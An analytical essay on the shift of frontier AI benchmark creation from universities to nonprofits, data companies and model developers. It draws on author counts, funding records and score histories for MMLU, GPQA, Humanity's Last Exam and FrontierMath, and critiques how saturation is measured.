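# How the making of hard AI benchmarks moved from universities to nonprofits and companies

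## What a frontier benchmark is and who made them before 2024

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers (the companies and institutes that train and release models) report benchmark scores in their launch announcements, and under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that surveyors used as a reference point for measuring heights.

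A frontier benchmark is one hard enough that the strongest models of its day fail much of it. A benchmark loses that status as models improve. Until about 2023, university groups wrote most of the frontier benchmarks for language models, which take in and produce text. Since then, many of the hardest and most cited ones have come from nonprofits, companies that sell training data, and model developers. This shift matters because whoever writes a test decides what counts as progress, and some of the newer makers do business with the companies whose models they test.

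### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, each with a reference answer or a rule for grading. For example, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published MATH, a collection of competition problems, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). One of its items asks how many different pairs a person can pick from six marbles, of which three are yellow and look the same and the others are red, green and blue. The reference answer is 7, because there is one pair of yellows and there are six pairs of different colours. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the reference answer, so nobody has to read the answers. The program ignores harmless differences, such as 1/2 for 0.5. Each answer is graded right or wrong, and the model's score is the share of items it gets right.

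Multiple choice is simpler still. MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has four options per question, so blind guessing earns about 25%. Even so, models can score below chance because of the scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that runs many benchmarks, found models scoring around 15% on GPQA, a hard science test with four options, because they wrote their answers in the wrong format and got no credit.

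Most benchmarks are split into parts. MMLU has five sample questions per subject to show the model the format, 1,540 questions for tuning, and 14,079 for the final score. All are public online. MMLU relied on other researchers not to train models on the final part, which was normal in 2020. A held-out set, in the stricter sense, is a set of items that the makers never publish. Epoch AI withholds most of FrontierMath, its test of very difficult mathematics, and lets outsiders read models' attempts at only ten public questions. When items are secret, the makers have to run the test themselves, and outsiders cannot check the answer key.

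A raw score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same items. Baselines from this period were rough. For MATH, six university students each worked through 20 problems in an hour. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. For MMLU, crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. The expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate based on the 95th percentile of real test-takers where that was known and an educated guess where it wasn't.

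### Saturation and contamination

Saturation is the point at which leading models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a calculation. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and work out how much of the gap could be luck. For a test of n items the standard error of the gap is roughly

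√( s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n )

and a gap smaller than 1.96 times this number is too small to trust at the usual 95% level. Suppose a test has 400 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. The standard error is about 2 points, so the gap would have to exceed 4 points to mean much. It is 2 points. The top five are indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, and the test is saturated. If the same five models had clustered between 10% and 12%, the gap would be just as uninformative, but Akhtar and colleagues would call the test stagnated, since a better model could still pull away from the pack.

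In their own analysis, they replace n with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. The 400 items then count as 20, and the standard error grows to 9 points. This choice is defensible, but it makes benchmarks look more saturated than the textbook formula would.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a version of BART, an old language model, on MMLU's published test questions. The model had 69 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It scored 89.71% on MMLU, above every leading model on the public leaderboard used for comparison, but below 3% on nine other tests. No serious developer trains a model this way, but the experiment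 shows that an MMLU score alone cannot distinguish knowledge from memory.

### MMLU, MATH and HELM

MMLU was itself a response to saturation. Researchers released GLUE, a set of language tasks, in 2018, and models passed its human baseline within a year. Models passed the baseline on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about as quickly. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and six co-authors at Berkeley, Columbia, Chicago and Illinois reasoned that models had been trained on much of the internet and that nobody was testing what they had learned from it. So the researchers built a test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

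Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A team of eight, seven of them at Berkeley, built MATH the same way from 12,500 American high-school contest problems, many of them already on a public website.

This was cheap mainly because examiners and contest organisers had already spent decades writing questions and trying them out on students. The models were also so weak that a student's exam could serve as a frontier benchmark. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9% on MMLU, and the three smaller versions did about as well as guessing. On MATH, models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that reaching 40% by increasing size alone would take a model of about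 10³⁵ parameters, and concluded that the field needed new algorithms.

The MMLU team checked for contamination. If GPT-3 had memorised questions, their wording should have been unusually predictable to the model and its answers unusually accurate. Instead, across the 57 subjects, those with more predictable wording tended to have lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.43 when the model saw no sample questions). This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because a subject's average can hide a handful of memorised questions.

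By 2022 there were plenty of tests, but each developer chose its own. At Stanford, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* that the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core tests they considered important, and that some prominent models had no test in common. Small changes in the wording of a prompt could also move a model's score on the same test from 30% to 80%. Their project, HELM, ran 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 tests under the same conditions. Most of the tests drew on existing datasets, though 21 were new or had played little part in mainstream evaluation. Coverage of the core tests rose to 96%.

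Running all this took $38,001 in fees to companies that sell access to their models, plus about 19,500 hours of computing on graphics processors. A well-funded university centre could afford that. But these figures leave out the time of the paper's fifty authors, and the time of the students who gathered MMLU's questions also went uncounted. Academic benchmarks were cheap partly because universities rarely put a price on student labour.

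### Companies and funders in the older record

Government funders brought benchmarking into machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when they wanted to know what their grants were producing. Sponsors' needs were therefore shaping the tests before language models, and benchmarking was not purely academic even before companies got involved.

The best measurement of who made the older datasets comes from Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue linking research papers to the datasets they use, and credited each dataset to the institution of its last-named author. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses. When they loosened the matching rules and counted 78,289 uses, nine institutions accounted for more than half: Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, Max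 Planck, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Three of the nine are companies. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets were funded only by corporations, the US military or the Chinese government.

These numbers need some care because they cover images as well as text, count datasets for training as well as testing, and stop in 2021. Crediting the last author's employer is also crude when a team spans several institutions. Concentration was growing more slowly in language research than elsewhere, but *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the rest.

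Companies were already making well-known tests for language models before 2023. DeepMind published a mathematics dataset in 2019. OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in 2021, and Google introduced BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Philanthropy also supported benchmark makers. Hendrycks held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, as well as one from the US National Science Foundation. After 2023, the balance among these makers changed, especially in who produced the hardest tests.

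### The new makers

Epoch AI studies trends in AI and both writes and runs benchmarks. Its money comes mostly from donations, and its *Our funding* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022. It made Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, with Scale AI, a data company that pays people to write and label material and sells the result to developers. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, specialises in agent benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps with tools instead of giving one answer. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Developers have also continued to make benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, followed HumanEval with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and SWE-Lancer,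 a set of freelance programming jobs.

### Five explanations for the shift

Cost, speed, secrecy, demand and the movement of researchers could each plausibly explain why the work moved. More than one of these explanations can be true, and some reinforce each other (a company with money can hire the people who know how to write tests). But they lead to different predictions, so evidence can favour one over another.

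Cost may explain the shift. Once models could pass ordinary exams, someone had to pay experts to write new questions, and running the tests also became expensive. Epoch AI relies on outside results for some benchmarks because running them itself would cost too much. If cost drove the shift, the price per question should have risen as models improved, and the hardest tests should come from whoever has the most money. University groups should still do well where questions are cheap, such as when a program can generate them, and a university group with a large grant should do about as well as a nonprofit.

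Academic publishing is also slow. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) report in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that the main AI conferences usually take five to six months from submission deadline to publication. A benchmark that is useful for only a year loses much of that time waiting to be published. If slow publication explains the shift away from universities, the useful life of benchmarks should have shrunk towards the length of a review cycle, and the new makers should publish outside conferences and update their questions often. Academics who post their papers online before review should lose much less ground.

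One explanation for the move is that hard benchmarks now need secret questions, because models may have trained on published ones, a problem known as contamination. Machine learning has strong norms of open data, as Koch and colleagues describe, and researchers earn credit when others download and use their datasets. A secret test conflicts with both, and it also needs a trusted body to guard the questions and run the models for years. If secrecy was the decisive reason for the move, models should score lower on unpublished questions than on published ones of equal difficulty. The new makers should also keep more of their questions secret than universities do, and academic tests with secret questions should have kept their standing.

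Demand may also explain the shift. Benchmarks are central to the marketing of AI tools, as Eriksson and colleagues point out, so developers want hard tests on which a new model can beat the old one. Data companies sell expert-written questions, and a famous hard test is a good advertisement for them. If demand matters, we would expect companies to fund the new tests, and the subjects to follow the products on sale, such as programming and office work. We would also expect companies to make tests that cost very little, which the cost explanation gives no reason to expect.

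Finally, perhaps the same people are still writing the tests but have changed employers. Hendrycks is the obvious example. He went from a Berkeley doctorate, MMLU and MATH to running the Center for AI Safety, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Dan Hendrycks*. Another profile titled *Dan Hendrycks*, from the research training programme MATS, adds advisory roles at Scale AI and at the developer xAI. If this is the general pattern, many names from the old tests' author lists should appear on the new ones, and the shift should have followed these people's job moves. The new tests should also use methods similar to the old ones, since their designers learned to design tests in the same university groups.

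## Counting who writes and pays for the tests that developers report

A simple way to measure how far benchmark-making has moved out of universities is to look up where benchmark authors work. Baack and colleagues did this for the tests that developers featured in their launch announcements in 2025. They followed eleven developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI in the West, and Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. These developers released 139 models that year. The researchers read the press release or blog post for each model and listed every benchmark for which the developer gave a score in a main table or chart, 231 in all. Most of the benchmarks had a paper, from which the researchers recorded where each author worked at the time.

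### Authors of the tests in launch announcements

Companies employed 43.9% of the authors, universities 39.0% and nonprofits 10.1%. For benchmarks from 2025, the company share was 49.3%, the university share 33.0% and the nonprofit share 6.8%. The overall figures include the 2025 benchmarks, so the difference between those and earlier benchmarks is somewhat larger than this comparison shows.

Share of benchmark authors by employer, in percent, from Baack and colleagues:

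| Employer | Everyone, all tests | Everyone, 2025 tests | Western authors, all tests | Western authors, 2025 tests | Chinese authors, all tests | Chinese authors, 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 43.9 | 49.3 | 52.3 | 64.5 | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| Universities | 39.0 | 33.0 | 38.2 | 27.9 | 42.8 | 45.4 |
| Nonprofits | 10.1 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 14.7 | 8.3 |
| Government, independent, other or unknown | 6.8 | 11.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

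The 64.5% is best read as the share of Western authors of 2025 benchmarks who worked for companies. Baack and colleagues' paper describes the Western columns as covering the tests that Western developers chose, but the documentation for their public dataset, *Benchmarking Cultures 25*, defines the same columns as authors from the West. The numbers fit the second definition better. Overall, 5.7% of authors have no clear employer, but none of them appear in the Western columns. Some would appear there if the columns covered everyone who wrote the tests that Western developers use, whereas none would if the columns sort people by their employer's country. The company share among everyone who wrote the tests that OpenAI or Google reported could be quite different.

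Universities' share of Western authors fell from 38.2% to 27.9%, while their share of Chinese authors rose slightly, from 42.8% to 45.4%. Two of the proposed explanations, slow publishing and the need for secrecy, can't easily account for a decline only in the West, because Chinese academics submit to the same slow conferences and have the same trouble keeping published questions out of training data. A cause more specific to the West, such as companies hiring benchmark designers away from universities, fits better. But a few large papers could also have produced the gap.

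Nonprofits lost a third of their share in these data. This is more surprising, because people usually say that nonprofits such as Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety took over much of the work that universities used to do.

Most of the fall in the nonprofit share happened among Chinese authors, where it went from 14.7% to 8.3%. In the West it fell slightly, from 9.1% to 7.4%. The share of authors with no clear employer rose from 5.7% to 9.6%, and some of them may work for nonprofits. If all authors with no clear employer are excluded, the nonprofit share still falls from 10.7% to 7.5%.

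The nonprofits' total share could fall even while newer nonprofits gain share, if an older one loses more. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute that trains its own models, is an older nonprofit that has long made benchmarks. The dataset includes its 2016 diagram test, AI2D, and its 2018 science test, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. Baack and colleagues single out the institute's large contribution when they explain why so many authors have both a university and a nonprofit employer.

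Finally, most of the 231 benchmarks are not frontier benchmarks. They include reading tests, speech recognition tests and a commonsense quiz from 2018, and 94 of the 139 releases were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The usual story of a move from universities to nonprofits and companies is about the hardest tests, and it is probably right about those and wrong about benchmarks in general. Nonprofits are easier to find among the hardest tests. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety made with Scale AI, was the ninth most popular benchmark overall and the sixth among closed models, which developers keep on their own servers.

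Developers also helped make 36 of the 231 benchmarks, or about 16%, and reported them for their own models. The share is roughly 29% among benchmarks from 2025 and about 10% among older ones. OpenAI alone reported ten of its own.

### Problems with counting authors

All this comes from one year of announcements. Baack and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show trends over time, but still write that industry "increasingly" publishes the benchmarks. Comparing 2025 tests with older ones is a poor substitute for a trend, because the older group includes only tests that developers still reported in 2025. Most benchmarks from 2021, for example, had fallen out of use by then.

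Company tests may fall out of use sooner than others. A developer can introduce a test together with a new model, and other developers may never pick it up. For example, the dataset's only source for GraphWalks is OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-4.1 model in April 2025. In the dataset, 38.5% of benchmarks appear in just one release. Someone doing the same count in 2021 might also have found that the newest tests had the most company authors. Settling this would require sorting the announcements of 2021 or 2023 by the same rules.

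Counting authors also gives large teams more weight. If ten university groups each published a benchmark with three authors, and one company published a benchmark with forty, the universities would have made ten of the eleven benchmarks, but the company would employ 57% of the authors. Companies sometimes list very large teams, so the industry share of benchmarks could be well below its share of authors. The headline figures don't weight every benchmark equally, but the dataset includes a breakdown for each benchmark that would let anyone repeat the count that way.

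Humanity's Last Exam alone would supply something like 30–40% of all authors in the dataset if every contributor counted. It lists roughly a thousand authors because the organisers gave credit to people who contributed questions. Baack and colleagues report that 198 authors with more than one employer make up 8.1% of the total, which implies that the whole dataset contains only about 2,440 authors.

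The researchers guarded against this by counting only core contributors wherever a paper marks them. This rule is sensible, but it affects who counts as having written a benchmark. For a test like Humanity's Last Exam, the core team designs the project, collects the questions and checks them, while outsiders write most of the questions. Many of those outsiders probably work at universities, so counting core teams will make such a test look less academic than counting the people who wrote its questions.

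The author count leaves out some of the most popular tests because they have no paper. One is AIME 2025, a set of problems from a contest for American high-school students, which was the most widely reported benchmark of the year and featured in 46.8% of the announcements in the analysis. Three others in the top fifteen are the 2024 edition of the same contest, another mathematics contest called HMMT, and the programming test Aider Polyglot. Meanwhile, 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in the announcements of only one developer. The author shares mostly describe these little-used tests and are less informative about the few that everyone reports. MMLU and MATH, both from university groups, were still in the top fifteen.

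Some dates are also wrong. Baack and colleagues name SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, as by far the most widely adopted benchmark of 2025, but OpenAI first published it in August 2024, according to the company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The error may have slightly raised the company share for 2025, because people at OpenAI helped to make the test. The test is also an example of mixed authorship. Its makers say on the SWE-bench website that they worked with OpenAI to create it as a subset of their earlier benchmark, and that people checked each task.

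The dataset also gives the wrong date for Codeforces, a website that has hosted programming contests since 2010. It lists January 2025 because the researchers took each benchmark's release date from the paper they linked to it, and the paper for Codeforces came long after the contests began. Two wrong dates among 231 entries would normally matter little, but one of them belongs to the most popular benchmark listed under 2025, and that year has only about 65 benchmarks.

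I don't expect any of this to reverse the result for Western authors, where companies lead universities by 64.5% to 27.9%. The nonprofit decline is much less certain, because a change of about three points could come from a handful of papers.

### System cards and the money behind outside tests

Developers also publish system cards, which are longer and more technical documents that report tests of a model at release. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. It finds that 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 run by organisations other than the developers.

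The 68% doesn't mean that developers wrote two-thirds of the tests in their system cards. The system-card study looked at who evaluated the model, while Baack and colleagues looked at who wrote the test. They found that developers had helped to make only 16% of the benchmarks that they reported for their own models in launch announcements. A developer that runs a university's benchmark on its own model is the evaluator, even though it didn't write the test.

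The documents also have different purposes. An announcement is partly an advertisement, and a score persuades customers only if they can compare it with something. A developer that wants to claim the best mathematics model needs a test that its rivals have also used, usually a public one that somebody else made. A system card has to report whether a model is dangerous or easy to misuse. Rivals' scores matter much less for that, and the developer may have good reasons to keep the questions private, especially if they concern weapons or hacking.

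Baack and colleagues found a very sharp version of this split, since none of their 231 benchmarks tested for safety problems or bias. None covered prompt injection, for instance, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Developers usually leave these subjects to the more technical documents, which the researchers deliberately excluded. Anyone who takes announcements as a guide to all the testing before a release will therefore overestimate how much developers depend on outsiders. Readers can learn little from system cards, however, about which benchmarks have become common measures of progress.

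Few outside evaluators appear in system cards, and the same ones recur across developers. Some receive money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate. The funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some overlap would arise by chance with so few evaluators and funders, but *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds the funding significantly more concentrated than random allocation would make it. The study covers only disclosed funding, so the true concentration could be higher or lower.

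Most of the donated money that the benchmark maker Epoch AI reports comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving's grants since June 2022 add up to $47.8 million, and all the other donations with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 96% of the itemised total. Its true share is a bit lower, because the list leaves out smaller donations and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder.

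This list also excludes the value of Epoch AI's paid work. OpenAI is listed as a client for developing FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025, and for a data audit and another FrontierMath project in 2026. Google DeepMind and xAI paid for model evaluations, and Anthropic paid for a small pilot of a new benchmark. METR hired Epoch AI to help build a software engineering benchmark.

Counting authors does not show who paid for a benchmark. Someone at Epoch AI who worked on FrontierMath is counted under nonprofits, although a developer paid for the work, which creates a conflict of interest. A count by funder would put FrontierMath at least partly with the companies. It would also change the university count, because university researchers take company money too. The shift towards company funding could therefore be larger than the shift in authorship, or it could have started earlier, while the authors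 still worked at universities.

### A registry that favours open tests

A third count makes the universities look much stronger. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, used a public registry of 248 benchmarks that Evidently AI, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, had compiled by June 2025. They built a network that linked benchmarks to their authors and the authors' institutions, and then ranked the institutions by number of links. Google came first, followed by Microsoft, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Tsinghua, the University of Washington, Peking University and OpenAI. (The tenth entry, in seventh place, is a group of authors with unknown employers.)

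Six of those nine institutions are universities. The older count by Koch and colleagues was similar, with three companies among the nine leading institutions. Judging only by these two counts, little seems to have changed.

But the change would be hard to detect in the registry. It covers benchmarks going back to 2016, so years of older work dilute any recent shift. More importantly, Cebrian and colleagues required a public paper, public code and public data under a permissive licence, and only 134 benchmarks qualified. A test with secret questions, such as FrontierMath, can't meet this standard. The rule is probably part of the reason Epoch AI, METR and the Center for AI Safety are all missing from the top ten.

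Cebrian and colleagues also tried to measure influence. They gave each benchmark a score of

log(1 + c) + 0.25 × log(1 + s)

where c is the number of citations and s is the number of stars, a kind of bookmark that programmers give to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The logarithms stop a few famous benchmarks from swamping the rest, since going from 100 citations to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. They then divided each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions and added up what each institution received. By their calculation, the top institution held about 31% of all influence and the top three held nearly half.

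These shares can't be right as they stand. The same paper reports the concentration of influence among institutions as a Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each institution's share. An institution with 31% would alone contribute 0.31², or 0.096, but the paper's index is only 0.042. The two figures can't describe the same distribution, so it's safer to use the study for its rough ranking and ignore the 31%.

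Even the ranking needs care, because the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to identify where people worked. They gave it an author's name and the paper's title and year, and asked for the author's main institution. If the model lacks that information, it may well return the organisation best known for the paper. This could matter a great deal for Google's BIG-bench, which several hundred people worked on. BIG-bench had links to 18.8% of the network and Google to 17.5%, compared with 6.2% for Microsoft, so this one paper may account for most of Google's lead.

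### People who changed employers and a project that became a company

Cebrian and colleagues also ranked individual authors, and Dan Hendrycks came first. Five people who wrote MMLU with him, Collin Burns, Steven Basart, Andy Zou, Mantas Mazeika and Dawn Song, were also among the ten best-connected benchmark authors in the registry. The top ten therefore included six of that paper's seven authors. A fairly small group of people can keep making the tests even as institutions rise and fall in a ranking like this.

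Baack and colleagues record each author's employer at the time of the paper, so Hendrycks, who moved from Berkeley to the Center for AI Safety, counts as an academic for MMLU in 2020 and as a nonprofit author for Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. The count shows a shift from universities to nonprofits, even though the same person, presumably with some of the same expertise, worked on both tests. David Rein, the first of eight authors on the science test GPQA, seems to have made a similar move, from New York University to METR.

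At least four of MMLU's seven authors, Hendrycks, Mazeika, Zou and Song, are also listed on Humanity's Last Exam. This supports the idea that researchers took benchmark-making with them when they left universities. But it doesn't show how much of the shift their moves explain, because a place on a list of a thousand names can mean anything from running the project to writing a few questions. Hendrycks is last, where the senior author usually goes, and Mazeika is nineteenth. Zou and Song come hundreds of names after Mazeika. None of the eighteen people listed before Mazeika had worked on MMLU.

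So the people who moved may have mattered more as leaders than as a share of the workforce. They knew how to design a test that developers would want to report, and they could recruit others to help. Two well-known examples can't establish whether this is the general pattern. That would require tracing the careers of the roughly 2,440 authors in the dataset, or at least of those who led the projects.

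Sometimes a project changes category. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at Berkeley. Visitors type a request, compare answers from different models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Developers treat the ranking much like a benchmark score, although Arena isn't strictly a benchmark because visitors keep bringing new requests. Baack and colleagues used Arena to help decide which developers to study.

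Arena became a company in April 2025 and began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses that September, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). Two researchers from the Berkeley project, Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos, were among its founders. By June 2026, the paid service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026), up from $30 million in January. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion at the start of the year, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

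Counting authors by employer understates the change in this case. The Berkeley team's 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena carries the university's name, so a study that records employers at the time of publication will keep counting it as academic work, even though a count by current owner would not. Hendrycks's move has the opposite effect, making the change look larger than it would in a count of individual people. Nobody has measured which effect is bigger across the field.

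The rising price of expert-written questions can't be why Arena left Berkeley, because its visitors supply both the questions and the judgements for free. But serving models to tens of millions of visitors a month is expensive, and few university groups could pay for it. Demand seems to have mattered at least as much, since developers and other businesses were willing to pay for detailed results from a ranking they already watched. Yet a similar plan failed for Yupp, a rival that started in 2024. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and sold evaluations to several AI developers, but closed in March 2026 because it never found enough of a market.

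## How quickly tests stopped telling the best models apart

Slow academic publishing can explain the shift away from universities only if benchmarks quickly stop telling the best models apart. Score histories are the most direct evidence of this, and four well-known tests have useful ones. University researchers led the work on MMLU and GPQA, while nonprofits and companies made Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath.

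### Four score histories

MMLU lasted longest. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020. By January 2025, when Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released *Humanity's Last Exam*, leading models were scoring above 90%. That was slightly more than the 89.8% that MMLU's makers had estimated for human experts, but developers kept reporting MMLU scores.

GPQA came out in November 2023. The best system its makers tried, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, scored about 39%. According to the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, experts with doctorates scored 65%, and skilled people from other fields scored only 34% even with access to the web. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported a score of 94.1%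 for Mythos 5.

It is less clear when GPQA stopped being a frontier benchmark. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, last updated in August 2025, already called it a former frontier benchmark because models had matched or passed human experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* credited GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but called it clearly saturated. GPQA therefore lasted less than two years if the standard is models matching human experts, and up to two and a half if it is saturation.

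Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started much lower, ranging at launch from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.5% for DeepSeek R1, which answered only the questions without images. By August 2025, Scale AI's ranking showed GPT-5 at 25.3%, a score also reported in the project's later *Nature* article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The top score in Scale Labs' newer ranking, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which was updated in September 2026, is 54.8%.

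These starting scores were low partly because the organisers rejected questions that the models of the day could answer. A new model could therefore score somewhat higher without being better, because it failed on different questions. This effect seems to have been small, though, because Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the test and scored 7.8%, below two of the models tested at launch.

Tools make a large difference on this test. A model with tools can, for example, search the web or run code, while one without them has only its training and reasoning. Scale's ranking excludes runs with tools, according to Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 both ways, and it scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% without tools and 57.9% with them, according to a table on jc-aiwiki. Anyone who compared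 the older model's score with tools to the newer model's score without them would see a gain of only 1.1 points.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch AI lets models write and run Python code while they work, so FrontierMath has no comparable record of scores without tools. When the test came out in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of the Mythos model, had reached 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, a later set of exceptionally difficult problems.

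Epoch AI had just corrected errors in 42% of the original problems, which raised every model's score. But the corrections can't account for much of the rise, because even if every faulty problem had been impossible to get right, the launch models would have solved less than 4% of the others.

| Test | Released | Best score at release | Recent high score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | above 90%, January 2025 | 52 |
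| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | about 39% | 94.1%, June 2026 | 31 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | January 2025 | 8.5% | 59.0%, June 2026 | 17 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | January 2025 | – | 64.5%, June 2026 | 17 |
| FrontierMath main set, with Python | November 2024 | below 2% | 87%, June 2026 | 19 |

### Comparing models near the top

Suppose one model scores 92% on GPQA Diamond and another 94%. On 198 questions, that is a difference of four answers. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

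√( 0.92 × 0.08/198 + 0.94 × 0.06/198 ) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points, which is more than the 2-point gap. The test would need about 1,250 questions for a gap of this size to pass the usual 95% threshold. On the existing 198, a new model would have to score about 98% to clearly beat one at 94%, and any errors in the answer key could put that out of reach. This calculation is a little pessimistic, because both models answer the same questions and a comparison that uses this fact can detect smaller gaps.

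At this level, a developer's policies can affect scores more than its model's knowledge does. The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 block some scientific questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when the testing firm Vals AI sent the blocked questions to the older Opus 4.8 instead. It scored 55.56% with those questions counted as failures. Anthropic considers the test saturated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

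Tier 4 of FrontierMath is even less precise because it has only 41 unpublished problems. A model that scores 88% has solved 36 of them. By the same formula, another model would have to solve eight fewer for the difference to be clear.

Humanity's Last Exam isn't saturated yet. On Scale's ranking, the leader is 8.3 points ahead of second place, almost six times the standard error, but the next three models are within half a point of one another. The exam's makers expect models to reach a "noise ceiling", the score beyond which errors in the questions hide any further progress. For the past year they have maintained a revised version, HLE-Rolling, so that researchers can switch to it when this happens. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists the original exam as a legacy test, along with GPQA Diamond and 500 problems from MATH, and uses a selection of 1,000 questions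 from the exam in its place.

A stricter scoring rule can sometimes separate the top models again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, groups simple questions into families of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right, but their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to get all four questions in a family right. Changing the scoring rule takes less work than writing a harder test, but it measures reliability, which may not be what the original test was for.

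### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Four famous tests could be unusual. Akhtar and colleagues looked at 60 benchmarks for text, most of which they found in the reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to get a ratio, R, and then calculated a saturation index of

exp(−R²)

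The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. They called saturation high at 0.7 or above, where the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

This count depends heavily on the researchers' decision to calculate standard errors using the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number. For instance, first and fifth place on Scale's ranking for Humanity's Last Exam are 10.3 points apart. That gap is about seven standard errors with all 2,500 questions, but only about one with the square root, 50. The index would then be 0.34, in the study's "moderate" band. When the researchers redid their analysis with the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same band. The ordering is therefore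 more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half were saturated.

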